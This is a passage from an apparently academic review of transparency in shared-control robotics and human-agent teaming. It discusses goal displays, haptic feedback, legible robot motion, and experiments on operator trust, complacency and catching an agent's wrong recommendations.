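The two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Belsare and colleagues measured whether the robot had the right goal, and Brooks and Szafir measured whether people let go of the controls. An operator can correct a wrong guess as soon as she sees it and still keep hold of the controls because she dislikes the route. The rich display in the later study added the alternative goals but not a path, and alternative goals don't help a person puzzled by a detour.

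The display that Hoegerman and colleagues used also showed no path, yet people steered less when they saw it. Each participant tried the robot with and without the display, so the researchers could compare the same person's steering in both conditions. Brooks and Szafir had to compare separate groups of roughly nine people, and could easily have missed a modest effect of the sphere. The evidence that showing the path helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that showing the goal alone does nothing.

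### When the operator is looking elsewhere

A display works only if the operator looks at it, which was a problem for one of the first headset displays in shared control. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) describes a wheelchair that changed the driver's command whenever it would have led to a collision, but did not infer a goal. Because a driver who doesn't know why the command was changed may be confused or frustrated, the headset showed the predicted path in grey on the floor, green marks on obstacles in the way, and two floating arrows, green for the driver's command and red for the corrected one. It also showed a rear-view picture, from a camera on the back of the seat, above the normal line of sight.

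Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course four times. One group saw the graphics in the first three rounds and was slower in all three. It was also slower in the fourth, when neither group saw the graphics, so part of the gap may have come from differences between the people in the two groups. There was no sign that the graphics made anyone faster.

The ratings help explain why. Participants gave the rear-view picture 4.1 out of 5 but the path and the obstacle marks only 2.4 each. The headset could draw graphics only in an area about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, and some participants rarely noticed anything on the floor. Many misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they should steer to match the red one. The rear-view picture, which they liked best, mostly showed them the room behind them and told them little about the robot's decisions. People who had it also turned their heads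 much less while reversing, which spared them some effort.

A later version added eye tracking. In *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) report that people using this version recovered faster from adverse events caused by a mismatch between how they understood the wheelchair and how it actually behaved. Recovery time may be a better test of such a display than the time taken to complete a whole course, because a driver needs little explanation while the wheelchair is doing what she expects.

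Even a clear display doesn't help a person who has turned away to do something else. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, distinguish passive feedback, which people see only if they look, from active feedback, which is designed to get their attention. Their passive display used a headset to draw the paths to all the likely goals, with less likely ones fading out. For active feedback, they built a wristband that squeezes and vibrates.

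An alarm that goes off too often is a nuisance, so the robot has to choose its moments. The system calculates how much worse its own next action would be than the best action for each goal, and averages this over the goals by their probabilities:

C = sum over all goals of b(goal) × [Q(best action for that goal) − Q(robot's action)]

The wristband alerts the operator when C passes a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS uses a similar gap between Q-values to pick moments for a summary. In their experiments, Mullen and colleagues set Q to the negative of the squared distance to the goal after the action.

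Suppose the robot is carrying a coffee cup towards two shelves, one 20 centimetres above its gripper and the other 20 centimetres below, and each has a 0.5 probability of being the operator's goal. The robot's best compromise is to go straight ahead. From a metre away, a five-centimetre step straight ahead is nearly as good as a step towards the correct shelf, and C is about 20. When the shelves are 20 centimetres away, the same step gives a C of about 83. With a threshold of 50, the robot would not prompt its operator until it was close to the shelves and its best step depended on which one she wanted. It would then vibrate the top and bottom of the wristband in turn to prompt her to push up or down, because it selects the prompt whose answer should reveal the most about her goal.

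The formula gives a C of zero whenever the robot's belief puts all the probability on one shelf, because the robot's own action is then the best action for that shelf. A robot that is certain of the wrong goal therefore never calls for help, and the operator discovers the mistake only if she checks.

Ten people tried the system while also playing a game on a screen at right angles to the robot. They scored higher in the game when they wore the wristband. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the headset alone did not reduce steering time compared with an ordinary screen or the wristband alone. The headset and wristband together did reduce it and also gave the best "teaching efficiency", which is the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by steering time. These two results overlap because both measures include steering time.

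Every condition included some feedback, so the experiment shows which combination was best but not how much any combination improved on no feedback. Several people found the headset uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with the wristband might do about as well, if the operator can see the screen while steering.

### Feeling the robot's correction

The control can also convey information to the operator through haptic feedback. *Communicating Robot Goals via Haptic Feedback in Manipulation Tasks* (2020) proposed using it to tell the operator which object the robot was heading for. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) used it to convey how far the robot was departing from the operator's command.

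In their experiment, 12 people flew a simulated drone through a forest by moving a stylus. Software calculated the command closest to the user's that would keep the drone clear of the trees, and the stylus pushed on the user's hand with a force proportional to the difference:

force = K × (safe command − user's command)

The constant K sets the strength of the force. If the user steered straight at a tree and the safe command curved left, she felt a push back and to the left. If her command was safe, it matched the safe command and the formula produced no force.

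Each participant flew with no help, with the force alone, with automatic correction alone, and with both. There were 48 flights in each condition. Without help, 26 ended in a crash, compared with eight with the force alone. Nobody crashed with automatic correction, because the software never let an unsafe command through. Adding the force to the correction brought people's own commands significantly closer to the safe ones. Participants ranked this combination first on every question, including which condition made them most aware of the drone's surroundings.

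Zhang and colleagues count the closer match as better agreement between person and robot. But some of it may be mechanical, because a force that pushes the hand left also moves the stylus left, whether or not the user understands why. Participants had been told only that they might feel forces, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who understood the correction from people who just let the force move their hand. Mullen's wristband avoids this problem because it does not push the hand that steers.

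The force is also ambiguous if it comes from a robot that infers goals. A push to the left could mean that the robot has inferred that the operator wants the tissues, or that it has inferred the cup and is avoiding an obstacle on the way. In the drone experiment, the stylus had no contact forces to transmit, so the conflict with mechanical transparency did not arise.

### A robot that expects its operator to react

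Showing operators the robot's belief about their goal changes how they steer, but the robot usually interprets their pushes as if they had not seen it. When an operator lets go because the screen shows the right object, an ordinary robot stops receiving evidence, so a belief of 0.75 stays at 0.75. The robot does not use the fact that she saw its guess and did not object, although this is useful evidence. Alignment still improved in the experiment of Belsare and colleagues, whose robot made no allowance for this, so the mismatch does not cancel the benefit of feedback.

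Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Transparent Intent for Explainable Shared Control in Assistive Robotics*, argue that the person and the robot each need to understand the other's intent. Hoegerman and colleagues turned this two-way relationship into a change in the robot's model of the person. In the ordinary model, people favour pushes that bring the arm closer to their goal with little effort, so each push has a cost:

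cost of a push = distance to the goal after the push − distance before it + size of the push

The last term stands for effort. When there is a display, Hoegerman and colleagues multiply the effort by the displayed belief:

cost of a push = distance after − distance before + b(goal) × size of the push

A person has little reason to push if the screen shows a probability of 0.9 for the object she wants, because the robot will get there without her, but more reason if it shows 0.1, because she has to correct the robot. The robot can therefore take continued pushing as a sign that the displayed goal is wrong.

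This matters most when two objects lie in nearly the same direction. In the earlier example, the directions to the tissues and the cup differ by about 16 degrees. Suppose the screen shows a probability of 0.9 for the tissues and 0.1 for the cup, and the operator pushes straight towards the cup. The push also brings the arm closer to the tissues, by 96% as much as to the cup, so under the ordinary model it is only weak evidence for the cup. If the push has length 1 and the constant that sets how strongly cost affects probability is also 1, the cup's probability stays at about 0.10 under the ordinary model but doubles to 0.20 under the new one.

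Both formulas assign zero cost to letting go of the stick, whatever the goal, so letting go doesn't change the robot's belief. The new method instead accounts for it in the blending, raising the robot's share of control step by step to a maximum while the stick is at rest and lowering it when the operator pushes. An operator who agrees with what the screen shows can therefore hand over the task by leaving the stick at rest.

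Twelve people tested the method on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt or pepper shaker and bringing it to a plate. They used an established shared-autonomy system without a display, the same system with a display, and the new method with a display. In all three tasks they gave the least input with the new method, and they rated it better at predicting their goals. Some of the reduction in input may come from the rule for handing over control rather than the new cost formula, since the method includes both.

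The method depends on the operator reading the screen. If the screen correctly shows 0.9 for the tissues, but she is watching the gripper and keeps pushing towards them, the new formula counts her pushes as evidence that the screen is wrong. With the same numbers as before, one push straight towards the tissues *raises* the robot's belief that she wants the cup from 0.10 to 0.19, almost as much as a push towards the cup would. If she kept pushing, its belief that she wants the tissues would settle at about 0.52, however clearly she steered. A robot with this model would need some way to tell whether its operator has looked at the display, such as the eye tracking that Zolotas and Demiris added to their headset.

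## Can the robot's movement show what it has inferred?

An operator who steers a robot arm usually watches the arm, so signals in its movement don't compete for her attention as a screen or a voice would. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) points out that signalling through movement also needs no extra hardware. The robot can take a path that makes its intention clear, even if another path would be shorter or faster.

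### Predictable and legible motion

The idea comes from research on robots that work beside people. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the motion. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compared the difference to handwriting. People scribble in a diary out of habit and with little effort, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read their writing.

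The two properties depend on probabilities that run in opposite directions:

predictability: P(path | goal)

legibility: P(goal | path so far)

To calculate the first, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If efficiency means a short path, the shortest path is the most probable, and each extra unit of length divides a path's probability by about 2.7. Bayes' rule then gives the second:

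P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour for a given goal is the distance travelled so far plus the shortest remaining distance to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal.

Suppose the tissues and the cup stand 20 centimetres apart, the gripper starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them, and one unit of length is 10 centimetres. The robot is reaching for the tissues, on the left. Halfway along the straight path, the gripper is 20.6 centimetres from the tissues and 25 from the cup, and an observer who started with even odds should give the tissues a probability of only 0.61. If the gripper instead swings 10 centimetres further left by that point, it is still 20.6 centimetres from the tissues but 32 from the cup, and the probability rises to 0.76. This path is 4.4 centimetres longer than the straight one, and an observer who already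 knew the goal would consider it only 64% as probable.

Predictability and legibility conflict only when the goals are hard to tell apart. If the tissues stood alone on the table, the straight path would be both predictable and legible. Exaggerating a path doesn't always make it more legible. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend in either direction suggests one of its neighbours.

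Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving earlier moments more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same kind of score.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the model matches observers' judgements. Some watched slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human moving towards one of two objects, and stopped the video once they knew which object it was. On a scale that rewards quick, correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

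Other participants rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object. A designer who assumes everyone expects the shortest path may therefore be wrong about what will look normal.

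The model also gives a wider swing a higher legibility score whenever there are two goals, however absurd the path becomes. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the path may be. In a follow-up experiment, 90 people saw the first half of a dot's path. Those who saw an extreme swing were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

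Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible motion also made collaboration with a robot on a physical task more effective and fluent than predictable motion did. The difference was smaller than the one between predictable motion and motion planned with no observer in mind.

### Revealing a belief about someone else's goal

In that research, the robot reveals its own goal. An assistive arm has no goal of its own, so Liu and colleagues argue that it should instead reveal which goal it has inferred and how confident it is. The woman at the joystick can then compare the inferred goal with what she wants. If she wants the tissues and the arm moves away from the cup, she can let go of the joystick. If it moves away from the tissues, she can correct it straight away.

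Shared autonomy also makes the robot's movement harder to read, because its signal is mixed with the operator's own push, and harder to plan, because she can push in a new direction at any moment and a planned path would soon be out of date. Liu and colleagues therefore have the robot choose one small move at a time, 30 times a second, instead of planning a whole path.

They describe their method as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, had already built a robot arm that exaggerated its assistance, though to teach people how to steer. If a notepad lies next to a marker, a push towards the notepad's far side is stronger evidence that the user wants the notepad than a push straight at it. Once their robot inferred that the user wanted the notepad, it bent the arm's path towards that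 side so that the user might copy the movement next time.

The study had 27 participants in three groups: one with the exaggerated assistance, one with ordinary assistance, and one with ordinary assistance and written instructions. Eight of the nine people with exaggerated assistance adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth kept pushing the opposite way, to cancel the robot's guidance and go straight to the goal.

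That person's reaction suggests a risk for any legible assistance. An operator knows where she wants to go and can see the direct route, so a deliberate detour may look like a mistake to her. It may also make her hesitate to give up control, as Brooks and Szafir suspected.

### Scoring each move

Liu and colleagues measure the legibility of a single move by treating it as if the operator had made it. The model of how people steer, which the robot already uses to interpret her pushes, gives the move's probability under each possible goal. The measure compares the inferred goal with its most confusable rival:

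legibility = log P(move | inferred goal) − log P(move | most confusable rival)

A value near zero means that the move would suit either goal. A negative value means that it would suit the rival better. The robot then picks the move with the highest total score:

score = λ × legibility + task value

The task value of a move is minus the distance to the inferred goal after the move, so moves that end closer to the goal score higher. The number λ sets how much legibility counts. When λ is zero, the system is ordinary shared autonomy.

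Suppose the robot has inferred that the operator wants the tissues, the cup is the only rival, and the robot is choosing between two moves:

| | Direct move | Curved move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if she wants the tissues | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability if she wants the cup | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Legibility | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Task value | −10.0 | −10.4 |
| Score with λ = 0 | −10.0 | −10.4 |
| Score with λ = 1 | −9.93 | −9.01 |

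The direct move scores higher when λ is 0, and the curved move scores higher when λ is 1. The curved move has 0.4 less task value but 1.32 more legibility, so the choice switches when λ is 0.4 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.3. Even a person who wanted the tissues would be less likely to make the curved move than the direct one, but the curved move is more legible because a person who wanted the cup would hardly ever make it.

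Jonnavittula and Losey's robot uses a very similar ratio. It divides a move's probability under the inferred goal by the sum of its probabilities under all the goals, which gives 0.52 for the direct move and 0.80 for the curved one. With only two goals, the two measures always rank moves in the same order. The methods limit the detour differently. Jonnavittula and Losey set a maximum loss of task value, so their robot would choose the curved move only if the designer allowed a loss of at least 0.4.

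The formula also explains why the arm swings out. The steering model's penalty for effort is the same whichever goal the person has, so it cancels when the robot compares goals. The rest of the formula rewards moves that end closer to the tissues than to the cup, and the reward grows with the margin. The robot can widen that margin by approaching the tissues or by moving away from the cup, and a curved path does both.

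To keep the calculation fast enough, the robot considers only full-speed moves within a cone around the straight line to the inferred goal. The cone also limits how far the robot can swerve in a single move.

A designer can't reuse a value of λ from one system in another. Legibility has no units but task value is a distance, so the balance between them depends on the unit of distance. If the distances in the table were in centimetres and the designer switched to millimetres, the gap in task value would grow from 0.4 to 4 and the choice would change at a λ of about 3. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' use of λ values of 5 and 10 in a simulation measured in pixels doesn't show that the motion was more exaggerated there than on their real arm, where λ was 1.

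### Who controls the arm, and when

A legible command is visible only if the robot has enough control for it to affect the motion. Liu and colleagues set the operator's share with this rule, here with the numbers from their experiments:

operator's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence × closeness

The confidence factor is zero while the robot's belief in its inferred goal is 0.6 or lower, then rises steadily to 1 at certainty. The closeness factor is zero while the distance to that goal is more than 80% of the size of the workspace, and reaches 1 when the distance falls to 10%. In a workspace 100 centimetres across, with a belief of 0.9, the operator would have 60% of the control at 80 centimetres from the goal, 45% at 45 centimetres and 30% at 10 centimetres. The robot contributes 40% of the motion even at the starting level, which Liu and colleagues describe as full user control.

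They argue that the robot should have most control near the goal because that is where telling the goals apart matters most. Dragan and Srinivasa's score instead gives the most weight to the start of a movement. An operator has good reason to agree with them, because the earlier she can tell which goal the robot has inferred, the more steering she can avoid. But she can get an early signal by letting go of the stick, because the arm's motion then shows the robot's command without hers mixed in.

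This handover does not depend on the robot's confidence. If the operator let go while the robot's belief was 0.55, the arm would move decisively towards an object that the robot barely favoured. Liu and colleagues intend the changing share of control to signal how confident the robot is, but the arm would look just as confident in this case as it would with a belief of 0.99. Liu and colleagues did not ask participants in either experiment how confident they thought the robot was.

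### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, 20 people used a game controller to steer a circle across a screen towards one of two targets. From the starting point, the directions to the targets differed by only about two degrees. Each person did 15 trials, five at each of three legibility settings, in random order and without knowing the settings. Halfway through each trial, the program paused so the person could report whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which target they thought it had inferred.

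| | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

There were only two possible targets, so 54% is barely better than guessing. The improvement is very large, but some of it may have come from the robot's inference rather than from people's reading of its motion, because the results do not separate trials where the robot had inferred the right target from trials where it hadn't. Participants knew which target they wanted, so anyone who felt that the robot was cooperating could name that one.

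Both legible settings significantly reduced the average size of people's joystick inputs, with no significant difference between the two. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the high setting and preferred the medium one. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should tune legibility to the task instead of maximising it.

In the second experiment, 15 people steered a real six-jointed arm to one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart, five times with legible assistance and five times without. With legible assistance, average effort fell by 27%, from 19.96 to 14.50. Ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10, and ratings of collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Tasks took 12% longer on average, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91, and the reported test statistic implies that nobody was faster on average with legible assistance. At its top speed of five centimetres per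 second, the arm could travel about six centimetres further in the extra time.

The saving in effort looks smaller once the extra time is counted. In the simulation, the researchers defined effort as the average size of the input over a trial. If they measured it the same way on the arm, multiplying the averages by the task times suggests that total effort fell by about 18%. Liu and colleagues consider the slower pace worthwhile because people with motor impairments often care more about physical workload and being able to understand the system than about speed.

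The researchers didn't pause the real arm to ask questions, because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and could have been unsafe. So only the simulation provides direct evidence that people knew which object the robot had inferred. The lower effort on the real arm is consistent with people knowing this, but they may also have steered less because a more forceful arm left them less to do.

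Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that perceived understanding is the "primary driver" of how good the collaboration feels. They base this on a correlation of 0.926 between ratings of intuitiveness and collaboration on the real arm, which does not establish a cause. Each pair of ratings came from the same person, about the same trial, at the same moment, and someone who enjoyed a trial would probably rate it highly on both scales. Legible motion also raised both averages, which would produce a correlation across the two conditions even if neither rating influenced the other. Their simulation also counts against the causal reading, because average intuitiveness rose by 1.65 points between the medium and high settings while collaboration stayed almost the same.

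### More objects, and wrong guesses

Both experiments used two close targets in nearly the same direction. If the targets had been further apart, a straight path would have been easier to read, and legible motion would probably have helped less. On a crowded table, bending away from the object most easily confused with the target might take the arm towards a third object. If the cup stood directly behind the tissues, no sideways swing could show that the arm was reaching for the tissues. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested crowded scenes or objects in line with each other.

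They also did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should help the operator notice the mistake, but the rule for sharing control makes it harder to correct. Suppose the operator wants the tissues, but the robot has a belief of 0.9 that she wants the cup, and the gripper is 10 centimetres from the cup. Her share of control is 30%. If she pushes directly away from the cup at full strength while the robot heads for it at full speed, the arm still moves towards the cup at 40% of full speed until her pushes change the robot's belief. Liu and colleagues warn that such assistance could make a wrong belief harder for the user to ignore.

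*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether legible motion helps people catch the mistakes of a robot working on its own under supervision. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could push it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the robot would have failed in either 25% or 75% of trials, sometimes by choosing a hole of the wrong colour and sometimes by missing the holes entirely. Its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading.

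The researchers found no evidence that legible motion brought earlier corrections or more accurate judgements of when the robot needed one, though they had expected both. The robot's record mattered more. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections when the robot usually failed, but 3% when it usually succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that people give an unreliable robot the benefit of the doubt and hold a reliable one to a higher standard.

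The study had ten people in each condition, so it could have missed a real benefit of legible motion. Its participants also only watched the robot, whereas an operator in shared autonomy is steering and may feel the arm pull against her. Still, the result gives designers little reason to assume that people will catch a wrong guess sooner just because the robot's movement makes the guess clear.

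## Does more information make operators perform better?

In one common kind of controlled experiment on this question, an agent recommends a plan and the operator only decides whether to accept it. The researchers choose in advance which plans will be wrong, so they can count how often operators catch them. This is much harder to do with a robot arm that somebody is steering at the same time.

A typical experiment adds information in steps, often following the three levels of the SAT model. At the lowest step, operators see only the agent's plan. At the next, they also see its reasoning, and at the highest, its predictions, its uncertainty or both. Researchers measure how often operators accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, how quickly they respond, how heavy they find the workload and how much they trust the agent. Some also measure situation awareness, for example by pausing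 the simulation to ask operators what is happening and what will happen next.

### Two experiments with different results

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to send a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent.

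At the lowest level of transparency, the screen showed a plan, such as searching a sector with a particular vehicle. The next level added text and a diagram showing how factors like speed and coverage influenced the recommendation. The highest level added what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara reports that adding the reasoning raised correct acceptances from 76% to 87% and correct rejections from 55% to 67%. Adding the uncertainty left correct acceptances almost unchanged, at 89%, but raised correct rejections to 81%. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty encouraged people to question the agent when it was wrong. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in the operators' workload or response time with the extra information.

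Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Sixty people each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through three missions of about half an hour each, while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. When icons on the map marked a possible hazard ahead, an agent suggested another route. It did this six times per mission, and two of those suggestions were wrong because the original route was safe. Participants learned from a commander's messages which hazards were real and which had cleared.

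One group of 20 read only that the agent recommended a change of route. A second group also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group read the reason and how many hours ago the report of the hazard had arrived. Of six wrong suggestions, people who saw no reason accepted 3.25 on average. Those who saw only the reason accepted 1.14, but those who also saw the age of the report accepted 2.65, so adding that line of text undid nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

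Wright and colleagues think the extra line was ambiguous. If a report of fog is six hours old, the fog may have cleared, but the agent's message doesn't help the operator judge whether it has. A statement that fog may affect a vehicle's speed does point her to the part of the plan she should check. This difference could explain why additional information helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. But the tasks also differed, and Mercado and colleagues tested the same people at every step, while Wright and colleagues compared separate groups.

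It is also unclear how the ambiguous line affected people. The convoy report says it encouraged complacency. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which analyses eye movements and responses, concludes instead that people with the most information were probably overwhelmed.

The questionnaires in the convoy study give little support to the idea that people were overloaded. People who saw the age of the report felt less rushed than those who saw only the reason (45.75 against 61.75 on the workload questionnaire) and less frustrated (34.00 against 48.50). This is weak evidence, because neither scale passed the strict threshold the researchers set for comparing all three groups. But people who saw the age of the report also did significantly better than the reason-only group on questions about the objects and people around the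 convoy. They seem to have coped well enough with the task as a whole, even though they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

### Performance, trust and calibrated trust

The convoy experiment shows that performance, trust and calibrated trust don't necessarily improve together, although researchers often discuss them as if they did.

Performance is the number of right decisions out of 18. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12. People who saw no reason for the suggestions averaged 14.1, those who saw the reason averaged 15.7, and those who also saw the age of the report averaged 14.7. These scores look fairly similar because most of the agent's suggestions were right, and nearly everyone accepted those.

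Trust, as reported in a questionnaire, was lowest among people who saw only the reason, who were also best at rejecting wrong suggestions. It was highest among those who also saw the age of the report, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Wright and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The group that saw only the reason also rated the system as the least usable, so a designer who chose the display with the best ratings would have missed the one that helped people catch the most mistakes.

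Neither a trust rating nor an overall acceptance rate can show on its own whether trust is calibrated. The trust scale in the convoy experiment ran from 12 to 84, and no point on it corresponds to an agent that is right two-thirds of the time. If an operator accepted 12 of the 18 suggestions at random, her acceptance rate would match the agent's reliability, but on average she would accept only eight of the 12 right suggestions, along with four of the six wrong ones.

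A more useful measure is how well the operator's acceptance tracks whether the agent is right:

share of right proposals accepted − share of wrong proposals accepted

This is zero for someone who accepts at random or accepts everything, and 100 percentage points for someone who never makes a mistake. It can be worked out for both experiments:

| | Plan only | With reasoning | With reasoning, plus uncertainty or age of report |
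|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle missions: right plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Vehicle missions: wrong plans accepted | 45% | 33% | 19% |
| Vehicle missions: difference | 31 | 54 | 70 |
| Convoy: right suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Convoy: wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Convoy: difference | 39 | 72 | 50 |
| Convoy: trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped people tell right proposals from wrong ones in both experiments, by 23 points in the vehicle missions and 33 in the convoy. According to Bhaskara, people in the vehicle missions also trusted the agent's decisions more at the highest step than at the lowest, though their trust in how it analysed information did not change.

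The researchers who developed the SAT model are more optimistic than the convoy results warrant. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers interfaces for a robot that accompanies soldiers and for managing a team of vehicles, reports that people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018), Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review their own research and conclude that the model is still an effective tool for calibrating trust. Two of them, Chen and Wright, also wrote the convoy report, in which the most informative display produced more trust and worse decisions than the next most informative one.

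### Complacency

Complacency means relying on an imperfect machine without checking it enough. It typically arises when an operator has several tasks to do at once and leaves one of them to the machine. Wright and colleagues list inexperience, heavy workload and a consistently reliable machine as conditions that encourage it.

The researchers count each wrong suggestion that a participant accepted as a sign of complacency. By that measure, people who saw no reason did no better than chance, and six of the 20 accepted every wrong suggestion. But accepting may have been sensible, because the researchers had told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original. An operator who wasn't sure whether the fog had cleared lost no safety by taking the detour, but could have led the convoy into danger by rejecting a right suggestion. Wright and colleagues raise a similar doubt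 about earlier experiments, in which operators may have accepted the agent's advice because they knew they had too little information to overrule it.

Complacency matters more as machines take over more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and, less strongly, reduced workload as long as the machine worked properly. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse, and they also had poorer situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as a route-planning agent does.

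van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, discuss a related problem known as the automation conundrum. The more reliable a machine becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when she needs to step in. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 100 decisions and its operator catches half of them, so that five get through. A better agent makes only one error in 100, but its operator has almost stopped checking and catches one error in ten. On average, 0.9 errors get through. The better agent is still the safer one unless its rare errors are more than five times as costly, which is possible if they are the unusual cases that nobody prepared for.

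Transparency might reduce this problem without giving up the benefits of automation, but how designers present the information seems to matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear plant operators. In two of them, the machine controlled individual components, and operators could see its activity next to those components on their normal displays. With transparency, operators perceived a lower workload, responded faster to faults and noticed more deviations. In the other experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators did no better at handling faults, noticed fewer deviations and checked the system's information less often.

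The operators in that last experiment may have been watching the agent when they should have been watching the plant. The experiments can't settle this, because the machine also did much more of the work when the displays were separate.

A machine that does more of the work also changes whom people hold responsible. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, had people work with a robot, varying how autonomous it was and whether it explained its behaviour. With the more autonomous robot, people gave more of the credit and blame to the robot and less to themselves and other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations may therefore stop people from blaming a colleague for something the robot did, but they are less likely to restore an operator's own sense of responsibility, which she would need to keep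 checking the robot.

### What the reviews conclude

In a 2017 review, Bhaskara found only five experiments and concluded that showing operators an agent's reasoning generally improved their performance, while further information did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. In one experiment, people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw only the reasoning used less fuel than those who also saw predictions of how each route would affect resources. Bhaskara also pointed out that none of the researchers had tested whether transparency improved people's mental models, which is how it is supposed to work.

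Van de Merwe and colleagues cite two later reviews, which each cover five experiments and share two. Their own search of work published up to January 2021 found 1,575 papers, of which 17 met their criteria. Participants responded to an agent's proposals in six of these experiments, supervised an agent and took over when necessary in five, and only monitored it in the other six.

They conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people respond to proposals or supervise, but not when people only monitor. Only two of the studies found an increase in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they rated the task as more *physically* demanding, possibly because there was more text to read.

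The evidence that more information improves situation awareness is mixed. Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and several of those found no effect. In one study, people did better on a test about the situation but did not rate their own awareness higher on a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence more than their awareness.

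About half of the studies had a military setting, and 12 used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Studies had between 10 and 176 participants. The reviewers recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, but did not combine the sizes of the effects. Their conclusion is therefore about the direction of the evidence, with little indication of how much an operator would gain.

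They also excluded technical reports, and the convoy report is one. None of the 17 experiments, as they describe them, involves rerouting a convoy, so their review seems to leave out the clearest case of extra information leading people to accept more wrong suggestions. Including it would not overturn the general trend, but it would weaken the case that operators benefit from information beyond the agent's reasoning.

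### Can an explanation make people trust a faulty agent?

An explanation may persuade an operator to accept a bad recommendation. The convoy results partly support this concern, since the people who saw the most information trusted the agent most and accepted far more wrong suggestions than those who saw only the reason. But showing only the reason had the opposite effect, so seeing an explanation isn't enough to make people gullible.

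The experiments may understate the danger. Bhaskara notes that in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants never encountered an agent whose reasons were false, for example because a sensor had failed. An operator shown a detailed, coherent account of a hazard that doesn't exist might well be easier to mislead than one shown no account.

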